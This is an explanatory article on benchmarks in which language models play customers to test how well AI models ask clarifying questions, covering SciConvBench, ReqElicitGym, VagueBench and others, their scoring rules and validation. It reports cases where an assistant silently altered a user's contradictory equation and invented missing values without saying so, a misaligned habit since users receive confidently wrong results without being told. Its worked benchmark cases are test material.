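# Simulated Users in Benchmarks for Gathering Requirements: Realism, Turn Limits and Forced Final Answers

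## What is tested, and how one simulated interview runs

Requirements elicitation is the stage of a software project in which an analyst finds out what the customer wants before anyone builds it. The analyst usually interviews the customer about their work, goals and tastes, then turns the answers into a specification, a written list of what the finished product must do. This takes skill because customers have knowledge they never think to mention, they struggle to put some wishes into words, and their views can conflict. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) lists all three problems among the reasons for interviewing customers.

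The same problem arises when someone types a request into an AI assistant. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants a website for searching stocks and generating reports. The request leaves open how the search works, what a report contains and its format, so an assistant that starts building at once has to guess all of these. In the benchmark that *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) introduces, the opening requests average 13 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the full requirement documents behind them average 193 requirements.

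A wrong guess may also be hard to notice. *SciConvBench* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants a simulation of flow past a cylinder but forgets to give the Reynolds number, which determines what kind of flow develops. The assistant can pick a value, run a plausible simulation of the wrong flow, and return a result that gives the user no sign of the error. One question would have prevented this, but questions take the user's time, so a skilled assistant asks when a wrong guess would change the result and only the user has the answer.

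Several benchmarks now test that skill. The *assistant* is the model under test. It asks the questions and, in most designs, writes the specification. The *simulated user*, a language model or a program containing one, answers in place of a person. The *hidden specification* is the complete statement of what this user wants, which the simulated user can see but the assistant cannot. A *hidden requirement* is any item in it that the opening request omits or contradicts. The *judge*, another language model, decides which requirements the assistant asked about and whether its final specification is right.

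### Why a language model plays the customer

Until recently, people played the customers in these tests. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) tested GPT-4o as an interviewer in 33 interviews with human participants, then checked the transcripts by hand for mistakes. Their bot drew out up to 73.7% of the requirements. While refining its instructions, the researchers had to act as both interviewees and reviewers, which they said made spotting errors more subjective. Jin and colleagues object that people are expensive to use in such evaluations and differ in behaviour and effort, and that a couple of scenarios with ratings after the fact cannot support a systematic comparison of models.

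Simulated users make it affordable to test assistants on thousands of interviews. Somasekharan and colleagues ran five assistants through 1,142 cases each, 5,710 conversations in all, and paid about $271 for the assistants' and the judge's calls. That figure excludes the simulated user's calls, and one of the five assistants ran on hardware the team operated itself. Every assistant also meets the same customer under the same instructions, whereas a person repeating the same interview would know by the fifth time what was coming.

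Repeated interviews can still differ, because the simulated user in ReqElicitGym runs at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that lets its wording vary. The savings also matter little if simulated customers behave unlike real ones. *Fidelity* means how closely a simulated user's behaviour, and the scores it produces, match what real people would give.

### One run from start to finish

ReqElicitGym, from February 2026, has 101 scenarios for building websites, with 632 hidden requirements in total, about six per scenario. SciConvBench, from May 2026, has 1,142 requests for help in fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations. A simulated interview runs in much the same way in both.

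People first prepare a complete specification, then remove details or, in SciConvBench, sometimes add statements that contradict each other. For example, one SciConvBench request asks for steady heat conduction in a slab but supplies an equation in which the temperature changes with time. The altered version becomes the opening request, which the assistant receives with general instructions, such as to ask one question at a time.

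The assistant then asks questions, and the simulated user answers them. In SciConvBench, the simulated user sees the opening request, the hidden specification and the conversation so far, but must answer from the specification alone. An answer that reveals a hidden requirement is called a *disclosure*. If the specification doesn't cover a question, the simulated user tells the assistant to make a reasonable assumption.

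This goes on until the assistant says it has enough information or reaches the *turn limit*, the maximum number of assistant turns per run (11 in SciConvBench and 20 in ReqElicitGym). At the limit, SciConvBench's software instructs the assistant to stop asking questions and write its specification from what it has, a step called *forced finalisation*. ReqElicitGym does not need this step because it scores only the assistant's questions and never requires a specification.

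In ReqElicitGym, the judge checks each question as it comes to see whether it targets a hidden requirement that is still outstanding. In SciConvBench, the judge reads the finished conversation along with the final specification. A correct specification counts as a *grounded resolution* if the assistant raised every missing or conflicting item with the user, and as a *silent resolution* if the assistant guessed or repaired at least one such item without raising it. The slab case ended in a silent resolution. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, asked for the slab's length and the temperatures at its two ends, then dropped the time term from the equation and never told the user that the request had contradicted itself.

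### The alloy case

A materials science case from SciConvBench shows a run in which everything went well. The opening request describes an alloy of two components, A and B, with 30% B by weight. It calls the alloy hypoeutectic and asks what fraction of it is "eutectic microconstituent" just below the eutectic temperature.

As an alloy like this cools, crystals of one solid, the alpha phase, form first. They contain less B than the melt, so the remaining liquid grows richer in B until it reaches a fixed composition, the eutectic composition. It then freezes into a fine mixture of two solids, called the eutectic microconstituent. To calculate how much of this mixture there is, one needs the eutectic composition and the composition of the alpha phase at the same temperature. The benchmark's makers had removed both from the request.

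Gemini 2.5 Pro was again the assistant. It first asked for the eutectic composition, and the simulated user answered 40 wt% B. It then asked for the composition of the alpha phase at the eutectic temperature, and the user answered 12 wt% B. After these two answers, the assistant wrote its specification, in which it restated all three compositions and said to apply the lever rule.

The lever rule is a balance of component B. If *f* is the fraction of eutectic mixture, then *f* parts at 40% and 1 − *f* parts at 12% must average out to 30%:

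40*f* + 12(1 − *f*) = 30, so *f* = (30 − 12)/(40 − 12) = 18/28 = 0.643.

The assistant included this result in its specification, although SciConvBench scores the statement of the problem and requires no calculation. A human annotator and three different judge models all gave the run full marks because both missing numbers appear in the specification and the assistant had asked for both without wasting a question. This is a grounded resolution. The assistant could hardly have succeeded any other way, since 40 and 12 are specific to this alloy and can't be inferred from general knowledge. The slab's contradiction, by contrast, has an obvious repair that any competent physicist could make without asking.

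The alloy run is short enough to show where the test apparatus, as distinct from the assistant's skill, can move the score.

The simulated user's answers can change the result. If it had given both numbers in reply to the first question, the assistant would have written the same specification after one question. But the run could have lost its grounded mark, because SciConvBench's scoring guide credits only items that the assistant itself asked about or flagged. If the second answer had been to make a reasonable assumption, an assistant that then chose 10 wt% B would have got 20/30, or 0.667, and failed. The simulated user's instructions rule out both replies in this case, since they require concrete values where the specification has them and forbid volunteering anything else. Real customers ramble, and some would not know the composition of the alpha phase. Some benchmarks imitate this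 with a *persona*, a set of instructions that makes the simulated user answer in a certain manner, such as vaguely or with contradictions.

Whether a run succeeds also depends on the turn limit and on what counts as a turn. SciConvBench allows 11 turns because no case has more than ten missing or conflicting items, which leaves one turn for the specification. By that count, the alloy run took three turns, two for questions and one for the specification. With a limit of two, the assistant could have asked only one question and would have learned the 40 but not the 12. Some designs instead set a *question budget*, which limits the number of questions and doesn't count the final specification. A question budget of two would have been enough for this run.

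The assistant ended the alloy run itself. If a two-turn limit had stopped it, forced finalisation would have made it either invent a figure for the alpha phase or write a specification without one, and the judge would have failed both. A benchmark that counted unfinished runs as failures would have reached the same verdict. In the slab case, the two policies can give different results. An assistant cut off before it had raised the contradiction could still repair the equation by guessing when forced to write, and the run would be scored as a silent resolution, which the stricter policy would not have recorded.

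### A short history

Fictional customers were first used for teaching. Real customers are hard to arrange for a class, so students of requirements engineering take turns playing customer and analyst. *GPT-Powered Elicitation Interview Script Generator for Requirements Engineering Training* (2024) describes this role-playing as the most common way to teach interviewing, but also as a heavy demand on teachers' time. By 2023, a machine could play the customer. *Exploring Emerging Technologies for Requirements Elicitation Interview Training* (2023) reports on robotic and virtual tutors that students interviewed for practice.

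Researchers used the same device, and one study comes close to the modern hidden specification. In *How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation?* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Debnath, 2022), a fictional customer studied about 50 user stories, which are short statements of what a user wants to do with a system. The customer then used them to answer questions from 58 analysts, in two interviews each. Unlike most simulated users, this customer could also take up new ideas from the conversation. The researchers compared the documents of 30 analysts with the original stories and found that only 30% to 38% of what the analysts had written contained content from the originals. Most of the rest refined the customer's ideas, and 12% to 20% was entirely new. They concluded that analyst and customer create requirements together. A benchmark with a fixed hidden specification does not test this joint work,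 so an assistant gets no credit for proposing a good feature that the customer had never considered.

Simulated users have a separate, older history in evaluating search and dialogue systems. *User Simulation in Practice* (Gohsen, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025) traces simulation in the testing of search systems back to the 1960s, but counts only a handful of such evaluations before 2000. According to *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), older simulators for recommender systems needed large amounts of user data for training and served one narrow purpose. A language model can instead simulate a user from a plain-language description.

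Before simulated users could generate answers, researchers studying clarifying questions had to collect the answers in advance. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues, 2019) presented a dataset called Qulac, in which two people may both search for "dinosaur" but want different things. Because nobody can write answers to every question a system might ask, Qulac has the system choose from a fixed bank of questions. Crowd workers had already answered each question for each possible intention, producing over 10,000 question-and-answer pairs for 198 topics and 762 intentions. Its successor ClariQ, described in *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020), kept a fixed bank for the first stage of a competition and tested the best systems with real people in the second. *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational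 Search Systems via User Simulation* (2022) then used both datasets to train a simulated user that generates its answers, so systems could ask questions outside the bank.

Later benchmarks follow a pattern that comes largely from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In its 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, GPT-4 plays a customer with private instructions about who it is and what it wants. The researchers rewrote the instructions until each task had only one right outcome. The assistant may take at most 30 actions, and its score depends on the final state of the company's database and on whether its replies contain the required information. The simulated customer cost $0.23 per task, so the researchers could afford to repeat tasks many times. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on an average attempt, but its chance of solving the same task in all eight of eight attempts was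 below 25%. In the later τ²-bench, the customer can also operate tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). *T1-Bench* (2026) extends automated customer service tests to workflows that span several domains.

ReqElicitGym tests requirements gathering itself, whereas in τ-bench an assistant gathers facts in order to carry out a task. Each ReqElicitGym scenario comes with a list of requirements to find, sorted into interaction, content and visual style, so the results show which ones an assistant missed and how early it asked about the others.

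SciConvBench added contradictions, with 572 such cases and 570 with missing information. It also separated grounded from silent resolution. This addresses a weakness Yao and colleagues had acknowledged in their own scoring, which could pass an assistant that processed a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

*Eliciting Specifications* (October 2026) is designed to measure how much the conversation improves the work that follows, which neither benchmark measures. It covers 189 tasks in which a model must write a formal specification in Lean, a language that a computer can check. The same model does each task twice, once from the original description and once from a description refined in a dialogue with a simulated developer, and is scored the same way both times.

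## Writing the hidden specification and the simulated user's rules

A benchmark's builders have to decide what the customer wants, how much of that the simulated user sees, which questions it should answer, and how it should reply when the specification doesn't cover a question. Published benchmarks differ on all four points, and each choice can change the same assistant's score.

### Choosing what to hide

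Most benchmark builders start with a complete task and remove information from it. Somasekharan and colleagues gathered well-posed problems from textbooks, other benchmarks and simulation tools. They describe a complete problem *y* by nine components: the objective, geometry, governing physics, material properties, boundary conditions, initial conditions, numerical settings, requested outputs and tool settings. The opening request is *x* = *T*(*y*, *z*), where *z* lists the components to alter, each labelled "missing" or "conflict", and *T* is the edit that alters them. The judge later uses *z* as its checklist.

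An author made each edit by hand, because which details can sensibly be left out depends on the problem. Experts who had not written the case then checked that it had one clear resolution and that the request did not give the answer away. After a pilot, the team also removed cases that all the tested models solved well. This keeps the test from being too easy but skews it toward harder requests, so the scores are a poor guide to how often an assistant goes wrong on vague scientific requests in general.

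For ReqElicitGym, Jin and colleagues took the instructions for 101 websites from the older collection WebGen-Bench and had three doctoral students rewrite each as a full list of user stories. The students then wrote a short opening request for each website, keeping the main functions. They compared the request with the list, and anything it left out or left unclear became a hidden requirement. The first author reviewed all the scenarios three times, finding 26 problems in the first review, 9 in the second and none in the third.

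*Don't Guess, Just Ask* introduces ReqClarifyBench (October 2026), which also uses the 101 WebGen-Bench websites, along with 240 games and small apps. A language model collected the requirements from everything the source benchmarks supplied, such as project descriptions, grading rubrics, reference code and tests. The model had to record the evidence for each requirement, which made it easier for two of the researchers to catch invented ones. ReqClarifyBench's websites average 165 requirements each, whereas Jin and colleagues' lists average about ten, of which about six are hidden.

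Part of this gap comes from how requirements are counted, since one user story can contain several small ones. But tests and rubrics also include details missing from written instructions. A customer with 165 requirements has a view on almost everything, probably more than most people have before they see a draft, while one with six hidden requirements is indifferent to most of what an assistant might ask. The same sensible question about the same website can therefore uncover a requirement in one benchmark and count as a waste of time in the other.

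Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, started from real requests instead. For their benchmark, VagueBench (November 2026), they took more than 100,000 messages to a commercial AI assistant and kept the 4,930 that were complete enough to have something worth removing. Language models marked each message's intents (what the user wants done) and details (how the user wants it done). The messages averaged 1.36 intents and 4.63 details. The researchers then had a model write two vaguer versions of each message. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications first loses only its intent and becomes "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". The vaguest version is "Help me work on this article".

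On average, the first kind of edit leaves 77% of the information in place and the second leaves 18.7%. The first kind can produce requests that hardly need a question, since almost anyone would guess that the writer of the bullet-point message wants a summary. Yet two human annotators judged that a question was warranted for at least 96% of such requests. But they saw the complete version beside the vague one, which an assistant does not, and that comparison makes any missing detail seem worth asking about.

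In RegretBench, the benchmark from *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), each question has several possible meanings, and the simulated user has one of them in mind. The researchers kept a case only if the ambiguity was visible in the question itself. They kept "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" because several forts share the name. They removed "What is Neymar known for?" because one Neymar is so much better known than any other that asking which one the user meant would be odd. This filter keeps an assistant from losing points for a reasonable default, but the researchers acknowledge that it may exclude subtle ambiguities.

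### What the simulated user sees

SciConvBench shows its simulated user the whole specification and forbids it to volunteer anything. In the prompt, Somasekharan and colleagues also tell it to give short answers that agree with its earlier ones, without explanations or new constraints. The advantage is that the assistant can ask about any part of the task, including parts nobody removed, and get a true answer. The weakness is that only an instruction keeps the rest of the specification out of the conversation. The simulated user also has the incomplete request next to the complete one, so it can easily work out what the assistant is missing.

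In two of the published conversations, the simulated user reveals more than the assistant asked for. In one, the user wants a simulation in CalculiX, a program for structural analysis, but the written description contradicts the attached input file on the element type and the load direction. The assistant first asked only about the element type. The simulated user replied that the input file was authoritative for the simulation, which settled the load direction too. The assistant asked about the direction anyway and received full credit. An assistant that inferred the direction from the earlier reply could have skipped the question and lost the credit.

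The other conversation concerns a hydraulic jump, the abrupt rise where fast water in a channel slows down and loses energy. The request was to use Bernoulli's equation, which assumes no energy is lost. The assistant pointed this out and asked how to account for the loss. The user agreed and told it to use the momentum equation instead, although the assistant had not asked for a different method.

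As this reply also shows, the simulated user gives way as soon as the assistant mentions a planted contradiction, because it has had the correct specification all along. But a real person who asked for Bernoulli's equation probably thought it was right, and the assistant might have had to explain why it was not.

Because so much depends on how well one model withholds information, Somasekharan and colleagues reran 80 cases with three different models as the simulated user, keeping the prompt and the assistant the same. Grounded resolutions ranged from 42.5% to 46.2%, a difference of three cases. Silent resolutions varied more, with 12 among the 40 cases with missing information when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the user and 18 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was. Somasekharan and colleagues write that Sonnet had a slightly higher grounded rate than Gemini and suggest that stricter refusals explain it, but their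 table gives Sonnet the lowest rate of the three. Changing the model had little effect on the grounded rate in this test, but the test cannot show whether changing the prompt would affect it.

ReqElicitGym keeps most of the specification away from the simulated user, so the user cannot volunteer requirements it has not been given. The judge checks each question before the user replies. Jin and colleagues then give the simulated user the conversation, the judge's verdict and the text of the one matching requirement, or no requirement if nothing matched.

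The drawback is that the judge's mistakes affect how the customer behaves. When the judge misses a match, as it did for about 9% of relevant questions in a check against human annotators, the customer says it does not care about something it wants. The judge is also instructed to look for a match when a question probes for new information, but has no such instruction for questions that clarify something already mentioned. Many hidden requirements are details of something already mentioned, such as the unstated criteria for a search function in the request. Some clarifying questions still uncovered requirements in the published runs, so the judge evidently does not follow its instructions strictly.

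Repeated questions can cause a related problem. Once the assistant has uncovered a requirement, that requirement no longer appears in the list the judge sees. If the assistant asks about it again to confirm it, the judge may find no match, and the prompt then instructs the simulated user to say it does not care. Only the conversation history, which the simulated user also receives, could keep it from contradicting its earlier answer.

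The simulated developer in *Eliciting Specifications* sees far more than an ordinary customer would. Its prompt contains test inputs and the reference Lean file. The file includes working code and the formal conditions that the assistant's side is trying to reproduce, which are preconditions on the input and postconditions on the output. The developer can therefore answer questions about edge cases that no annotator thought to write down, such as ties and empty lists.

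The rules restrict the form of the developer's answers, which must be in plain language, at most three sentences long, and limited to the question asked. The developer may not write Lean code or formulas, or copy the reference conditions. These rules guard against leaked wording, where the assistant scores well by pasting the answer key into its specification. The developer can still describe a postcondition in English when the assistant asks what the output must satisfy. The paper treats this as the intended way for the assistant to get the information, and limits its claims to answers that come from a reference.

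Such a developer may also report accidental behavior in the reference code as a requirement. For example, the code might return the first of two equal values only because of how its loop is written, but a developer asked about ties could say that this behavior is required. Each question also reaches the developer as a single message without the earlier exchange, so a follow-up such as "and for negative numbers?" makes sense only if the assistant repeats the context.

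### Which questions earn an answer

VagueBench gives the most detailed matching rules. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the user types only "Palo Alto Japanese food" but wants a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue that suits a business dinner, costs about $120 a head and ideally has a private room. The simulated user's prompt lists each hidden item with trigger words and a scripted reply. The triggers for the budget are "budget", "price" and "spending". The model matches by meaning, so asking roughly how much the user wants to spend also gets the budget reply.

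Five rules govern the replies:

1. A question that matches a hidden item releases that item in a short, natural answer.
2. A question that matches nothing gets a deflection.
3. The user never volunteers an item, even if the question comes close to it.
4. The user releases each item once. If the assistant asks again, the user says it has already mentioned this or repeats the value, and the assistant gets no further credit.
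5. A question that matches several items releases all of them.

Under the third rule, an open question reveals little. In Zhang and colleagues' example, "any requirements for your meal?" releases only the occasion, though a real diner would quite likely mention the price or the private room as well. Under the fifth rule, however, "which city and what occasion?" releases both items. The rules therefore favor naming several topics in one question over asking an open question, even though the open question is the one that could bring up a topic the assistant had not thought of.

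Other benchmarks instead reward asking about one thing at a time. SciConvBench's instructions forbid the assistant to join two requests with "and". In ReqElicitGym, the judge can name only one matching requirement per question, so a question that covers three requirements reveals only one. An assistant tuned to either benchmark would score lower on VagueBench than it could, for reasons that have little to do with how well it interviews people.

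Scripted replies make the user consistent, but they also preserve any errors in the annotation. In the restaurant example, a private room is "ideally" wanted in the full wish, required in the list of hidden items, and preferred in the scripted reply. An assistant that relies on the reply understands the user correctly but still disagrees with the list. Other replies in the example repeat the annotations almost word for word, so an assistant can copy them into its answer without interpreting anything.

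RegretBench gives the simulated user even less freedom. For each question, Ta and colleagues store the possible meanings and the variables that distinguish them. If a question might concern a male or a female contestant, for example, one variable is gender. The assistant can ask for clarification in any words, and software maps its request to the closest stored variable or marks it "unsupported". After a match, the software can return a structured value such as "gender: male", which a language model turns into a sentence. This leaves little room for volunteered information. It also lets the researchers calculate what a good questioner would have done with the same variables. The benchmark is named after regret, the value an assistant loses compared with that questioner.

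An unsupported question uncovers nothing and lowers the assistant's score. The researchers acknowledge that the software may occasionally reject a useful question, and they list asking about several things at once as a common cause of rejection. In one set of instructions they tested, they told the assistant not to ask "Which person do you mean?" when it could ask about something more concrete, such as occupation or era. Yet most people would ask that question, and the user could answer it with a full name. The researchers' own filter kept "What did Bernoulli discover?" on the grounds that it is reasonable to ask which Bernoulli the user means.

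*Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) has the strictest rule here. It uses PACIFIC, an older collection of conversations about financial data, and gives the simulated user one reference question and one reference reply for each ambiguous request. GPT-4o returns the reference reply if the assistant's question means the same as the reference question, and the word "irrelevant" otherwise. This prevents the simulated user from leaking information, but the assistant can get the answer only by asking for the same detail as the reference question. If that detail is the year, an assistant that asks which product line the user means learns nothing, however sensible its question.

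This rule weakens the paper's main conclusion. Su and Healey trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to ask when a request was ambiguous. Even when the models correctly chose to ask, their final answers were right only 28% and 18% of the time. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty is using the user's reply. But those percentages cover every run in which the model asked something. As the researchers note, the model may have asked the wrong thing, and if the reply was "irrelevant", it had nothing useful to work with.

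The table sets these five designs side by side, with the reply each one gives when a question fails to match.

| Benchmark | What the simulated user works from | What earns an answer | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciConvBench, by Somasekharan and colleagues | The whole specification | The specification covers the question | The user tells the assistant to make a reasonable assumption |
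| ReqElicitGym, by Jin and colleagues | At most one requirement per question | The judge links the question to an outstanding requirement | The user says it does not care |
| VagueBench, by Zhang and colleagues | The whole wish, with triggers and scripted replies | The question fits an item's triggers in meaning | A random deflection, such as "you decide for me" |
| RegretBench, by Ta and colleagues | One chosen meaning and a persona | Software maps the question to a stored variable | The assistant learns nothing and loses points |
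| PACIFIC, as Su and Healey ran it | One reference question and its reply | The question means the same as the reference question | "Irrelevant" |

### When the specification has no answer

No annotator can foresee every reasonable question, so the reply in the last column comes up often. A case from Somasekharan and colleagues shows how much that reply can matter. The user wants to simulate how an L-shaped structure deforms. The shape is a square of side 1 with a square of side 0.5 cut out of one corner. Two outer edges are clamped so they cannot move, and a horizontal load of 26,500 pascals acts on the right edge. The request also specifies that the mesh, the grid of small elements on which the software calculates, has 64 elements per edge.

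According to the paper, the request omits which two outer edges are clamped and that the inner edges of the cut-out carry no load. The assistant, Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked about neither. It first asked which direction gravity acts in, and the user replied, "Make a reasonable assumption based on best practices." It then asked whether the mesh should be a uniform 64-by-64 grid with the top-right quarter removed, and got the same reply. It asked nothing more, and its specification clamped the left and bottom edges and declared all the remaining edges free of load. Both choices matched the hidden specification, so the run counts as a silent resolution.

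The case is less clear than the paper suggests. The request, as the paper prints it, already gives the clamped edges as *x* = 0 and *y* = 0, which are the left and bottom edges. If the assistant saw those coordinates, it copied them from the request and didn't need to ask about them, so the annotation is wrong. The only missing information would then be the condition on the inner edges. In the usual finite-element formulation, an edge with no stated condition carries no load, so many engineers wouldn't ask about it either.

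The paper also dismisses both of the assistant's questions as irrelevant to the planted gaps. But the question about the mesh was a good one, because it identified a real ambiguity that nobody had annotated. The outer edges of the L have different lengths, so "64 elements per edge" does not fix the element size, and whoever sets up the simulation has to choose it. The reply gave the assistant no useful information, and the question earned no credit in the benchmark's precision score, which is the share of an assistant's questions that concern planted gaps.

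Whether the fallback reply is lifelike depends on the question. People do leave technical details to an expert, so "whatever is standard" is a believable answer about a mesh, but it is much less believable about facts that the user must know. In the slab case from the previous section, the simulated user answered all three of the assistant's questions about the slab with the same sentence, which few people would do. The assistant then made up a slab one metre long, at 100 degrees Celsius on one side and 25 on the other. Someone with an actual slab would have known its length, and someone working on a textbook exercise might have said to leave the length as a symbol.

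The reply also gives the assistant permission to guess. This permission covers one question, but an assistant can easily conclude that the user wants to leave the details to others, and stop asking. The standard instructions in SciConvBench encourage this by telling the assistant to choose the physically correct option if the user says to make assumptions. Both transcripts fit this explanation, but two conversations cannot establish it.

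Somasekharan and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro using simpler instructions with no mention of assumptions, and silent resolutions still occurred, so the instruction can't be the only cause. The effect of the fallback reply remains untested because the simulated user was the same in both runs. A direct test would change only that reply, for example to "I have no preference about that, but ask me about anything else."

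The deflections in VagueBench are more varied. The simulated user picks at random from replies such as "I haven't decided yet" and "no particular preference", so that the wording gives no hint of what remains hidden. The assistant can still infer from any deflection that its question matched nothing. Picking at random also ignores the difference in meaning between these replies. The assistant may choose for a customer who has no preference, but a good interviewer would come back to a question the customer hasn't decided yet.

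These replies have a larger effect when a model learns from them. Zhang and colleagues use the same simulated user to prepare training data. A model proposes several questions at each turn, the simulated user answers each one, and the training favours questions that released more information or led to better final answers. Questions that released nothing serve as negative examples. The model therefore learns to avoid irrelevant questions, as intended, but it also learns to avoid sensible questions about anything the annotators left out, because neither kind releases any information.

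### Personas from real coding sessions

The simulated users described so far are mostly clear and cooperative. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* objects that real people differ in how they express their needs, how much they reveal and how often they change their minds. The personas in ReqClarifyBench come from SWE-chat, a large collection of conversations between software developers and AI coding agents. SWE-chat already sorts its users into four types, and the researchers adopted three of them, which together make up about 80% of the collection:

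- The *Expert Nitpicker* gives accurate, detailed answers and keeps the same goals throughout.
- The *Vague Requester* describes needs in broad terms and leaves many details open.
- The *Mind Changer* revises the requirements as the conversation goes on.

The researchers refined each persona's description by studying the matching conversations, then gave it to GPT-5.6-Sol, which plays the user and can see the full requirement document. Two annotators who were not told which persona was in use could nearly always identify it. This shows that the three personas differ from one another, but showing that they behave like the developers in SWE-chat would require a comparison with the original conversations.

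Another difference from the source is that the developers in SWE-chat were working with a coding agent and could react to code as it appeared, whereas the simulated users in ReqClarifyBench answer an interviewer before any code exists. Trying a feature could give a developer a reason to change course, but a simulated Mind Changer has to change its requirements without seeing any software.

The judge compares the assistant's final document with the same list of requirements whichever persona was answering, which causes problems with two of the personas. If a Mind Changer's final wishes differ from the list, an assistant that records them faithfully loses a point for violating a requirement. The Vague Requester can withhold a detail however well the assistant asks, and the assistant still loses credit for leaving it out. All six models in the study scored lower with these two personas than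 with the Expert Nitpicker, and some of that drop may reflect information that no assistant could have obtained.

RegretBench builds its personas from adjustable settings instead of recorded conversations. Ta and colleagues set levels of cooperation, vagueness, contradiction, patience and verbosity, and combine them into a cooperative, a vague and a contradictory user. A researcher could change one setting at a time, which makes it easier to find out which trait causes an effect. However, the combinations may not resemble real people, and the researchers say that their personas cannot fully capture real behaviour.

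### Making disclosure depend on how the assistant behaves

In nearly all of these designs, whether the simulated user answers a question depends only on its subject, not on whether the assistant explained why it was asking, took earlier answers into account or has just asked five pointless questions. Given enough turns, an assistant could work through a long checklist and collect every requirement the checklist covers. Real people interviewed that way would get bored, give shorter answers and eventually want to stop.

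Most benchmarks handle repeated or inefficient questions through the score or the turn limit. The patience setting in RegretBench goes further by acting on the user. Ta and colleagues describe it as the user's tolerance for such questions, so a run of them could change what the user is willing to say next. They report results only for whole personas, so the effect of patience alone is unknown. In VagueBench, the user points out when it has already answered a question, but it is just as willing to answer the next one.

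A fuller version would attach a condition to each hidden requirement. The user might mention a budget only after the assistant has explained what the figure is for, or object to a layout only after the assistant has described one. After several redundant questions, the user might answer in a single word. Asking many questions would then not be enough, because the assistant would also have to make the user willing and able to answer them.

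Such rules would make the builders decide what counts as good conduct, and an assistant could fail for being polite or thorough in a way they had not foreseen, much as a sensible question now fails when nobody has annotated its subject. A condition is also harder to check than a fact. A website's need for a search box is in the specification, but only evidence from real interviews can support the claim that a customer would have held back the budget until the assistant explained itself.

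## Checking the simulated user against real people

A simulated user can resemble a real customer in one respect and differ in another, so a claim to have validated one means little without knowing what the researchers compared. Published checks test four different things:

- *Obedience*: the simulated user follows its script, reveals what its rules tell it to reveal and keeps to its persona.
- *Wording*: its messages read like messages that people write.
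- *Disclosure*: it gives up a hidden requirement at the points in an interview where a person would.
- *Agreement about assistants*: an assistant that does well with the simulated user also does well with people.

Readers take a benchmark score as a forecast of how an assistant will do with real customers, so tests with simulated users need to give results similar to tests with real ones. How similar depends on the claim. To show that one assistant interviews better than another, the two kinds of test only have to rank the assistants in the same order, but the scores have to match if the claim is that an assistant uncovers a third of what customers want.

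The other properties matter to the extent that they support that agreement. Obedience matters because the judge marks the assistant against the specification, even if the simulated user has departed from it. Disclosure matters because an assistant can only guess at requirements it was never told. Wording matters least, since typos and short sentences affect a score only if they change what the assistant does. But testing agreement directly takes many conversations with people, so benchmark builders usually check something easier.

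### Replaying 33 interviews

Jin and colleagues tested whether ReqElicitGym's simulated user discloses requirements when real people do. They took transcripts of 33 interviews between people, 15 about a booking system for a hair and nail salon and 18 about one for a chain of ski resorts. They gave the simulated user each of the interviewers' 555 turns, in the original order, and compared its replies with the human customers' replies. They counted a premature disclosure if the simulated user revealed a requirement at a point where the person had not, and a missed disclosure if it withheld one the person had revealed.

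The rate of premature disclosure was 0.08 and the rate of missed disclosure was 0.13. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73 overall, with 0.78 for the salon and 0.69 for the ski resorts.

Kappa corrects the raw rate of agreement for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of turns on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each disclosed at its usual rate but on random turns. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

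Suppose a person reveals something in 20 of 100 turns. A simulated user that never revealed anything would agree with the person on 80 turns but have a kappa of 0. One with roughly the published error rates would miss 3 of the 20 disclosures and add 6 of its own, so it would agree with the person on 91 turns. It would disclose something in 23 turns, so chance agreement would be 0.20 × 0.23 + 0.80 × 0.77 = 0.662. Kappa would then be (0.91 − 0.662)/(1 − 0.662) = 0.73. By a common convention, anything above 0.60 counts as substantial agreement.

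The result supports the benchmark less than it appears to. In the replay, human annotators labeled each question as relevant or not to a hidden requirement, and the simulated user relied largely on that label to decide whether to answer or brush the question off. In the benchmark, the label comes from the judge, which missed about 9% of relevant questions. If the judge's errors and the simulated user's errors are independent, roughly one relevant question in five would go unanswered (1 − 0.91 × 0.87 = 0.21).

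Jin and colleagues also leave unclear what the kappa compares. They describe a comparison with the customers' actual replies, but caption the results as agreement with annotators on whether a requirement *should* be disclosed. If the caption is right, annotators supplied both the simulated user's instructions and the labels used to score it, so the test measures how well it follows instructions.

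A replay also can't show how a conversation would have developed. Suppose the salon owner mentions that some stylists rent their chairs, and the interviewer then asks how the rent works. If the simulated user never mentions the renting, the next question in the transcript is still about rent. In a live interview the subject might never have come up, so the interviewer might have missed several disclosures where the replay records only one.

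The customers in the transcripts were role-players, a limitation that Jin and colleagues do not spell out. The interviews come from a teaching experiment that Ferrari, Spoletini and colleagues (2020) ran in a graduate course at an American university and reported in *SAPEER and REVERSESAPEER*. Seven tutors played the owners of the salon and the ski resort, and students interviewed them over Skype for at most 15 minutes. To keep the tutors consistent, the researchers gave them common instructions, a two-hour meeting and a shared chat channel. These tutors probably behaved more like a scripted simulated user than an actual salon owner would. The student interviewers were novices, and an AI assistant may phrase its questions quite differently.

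### Whether the simulated user's mistakes reach the score

ReqElicitGym's main score is the share of hidden requirements that the assistant elicits. The judge credits each requirement before the simulated user replies, so even a nonsensical reply to a good question does not directly lower the score.

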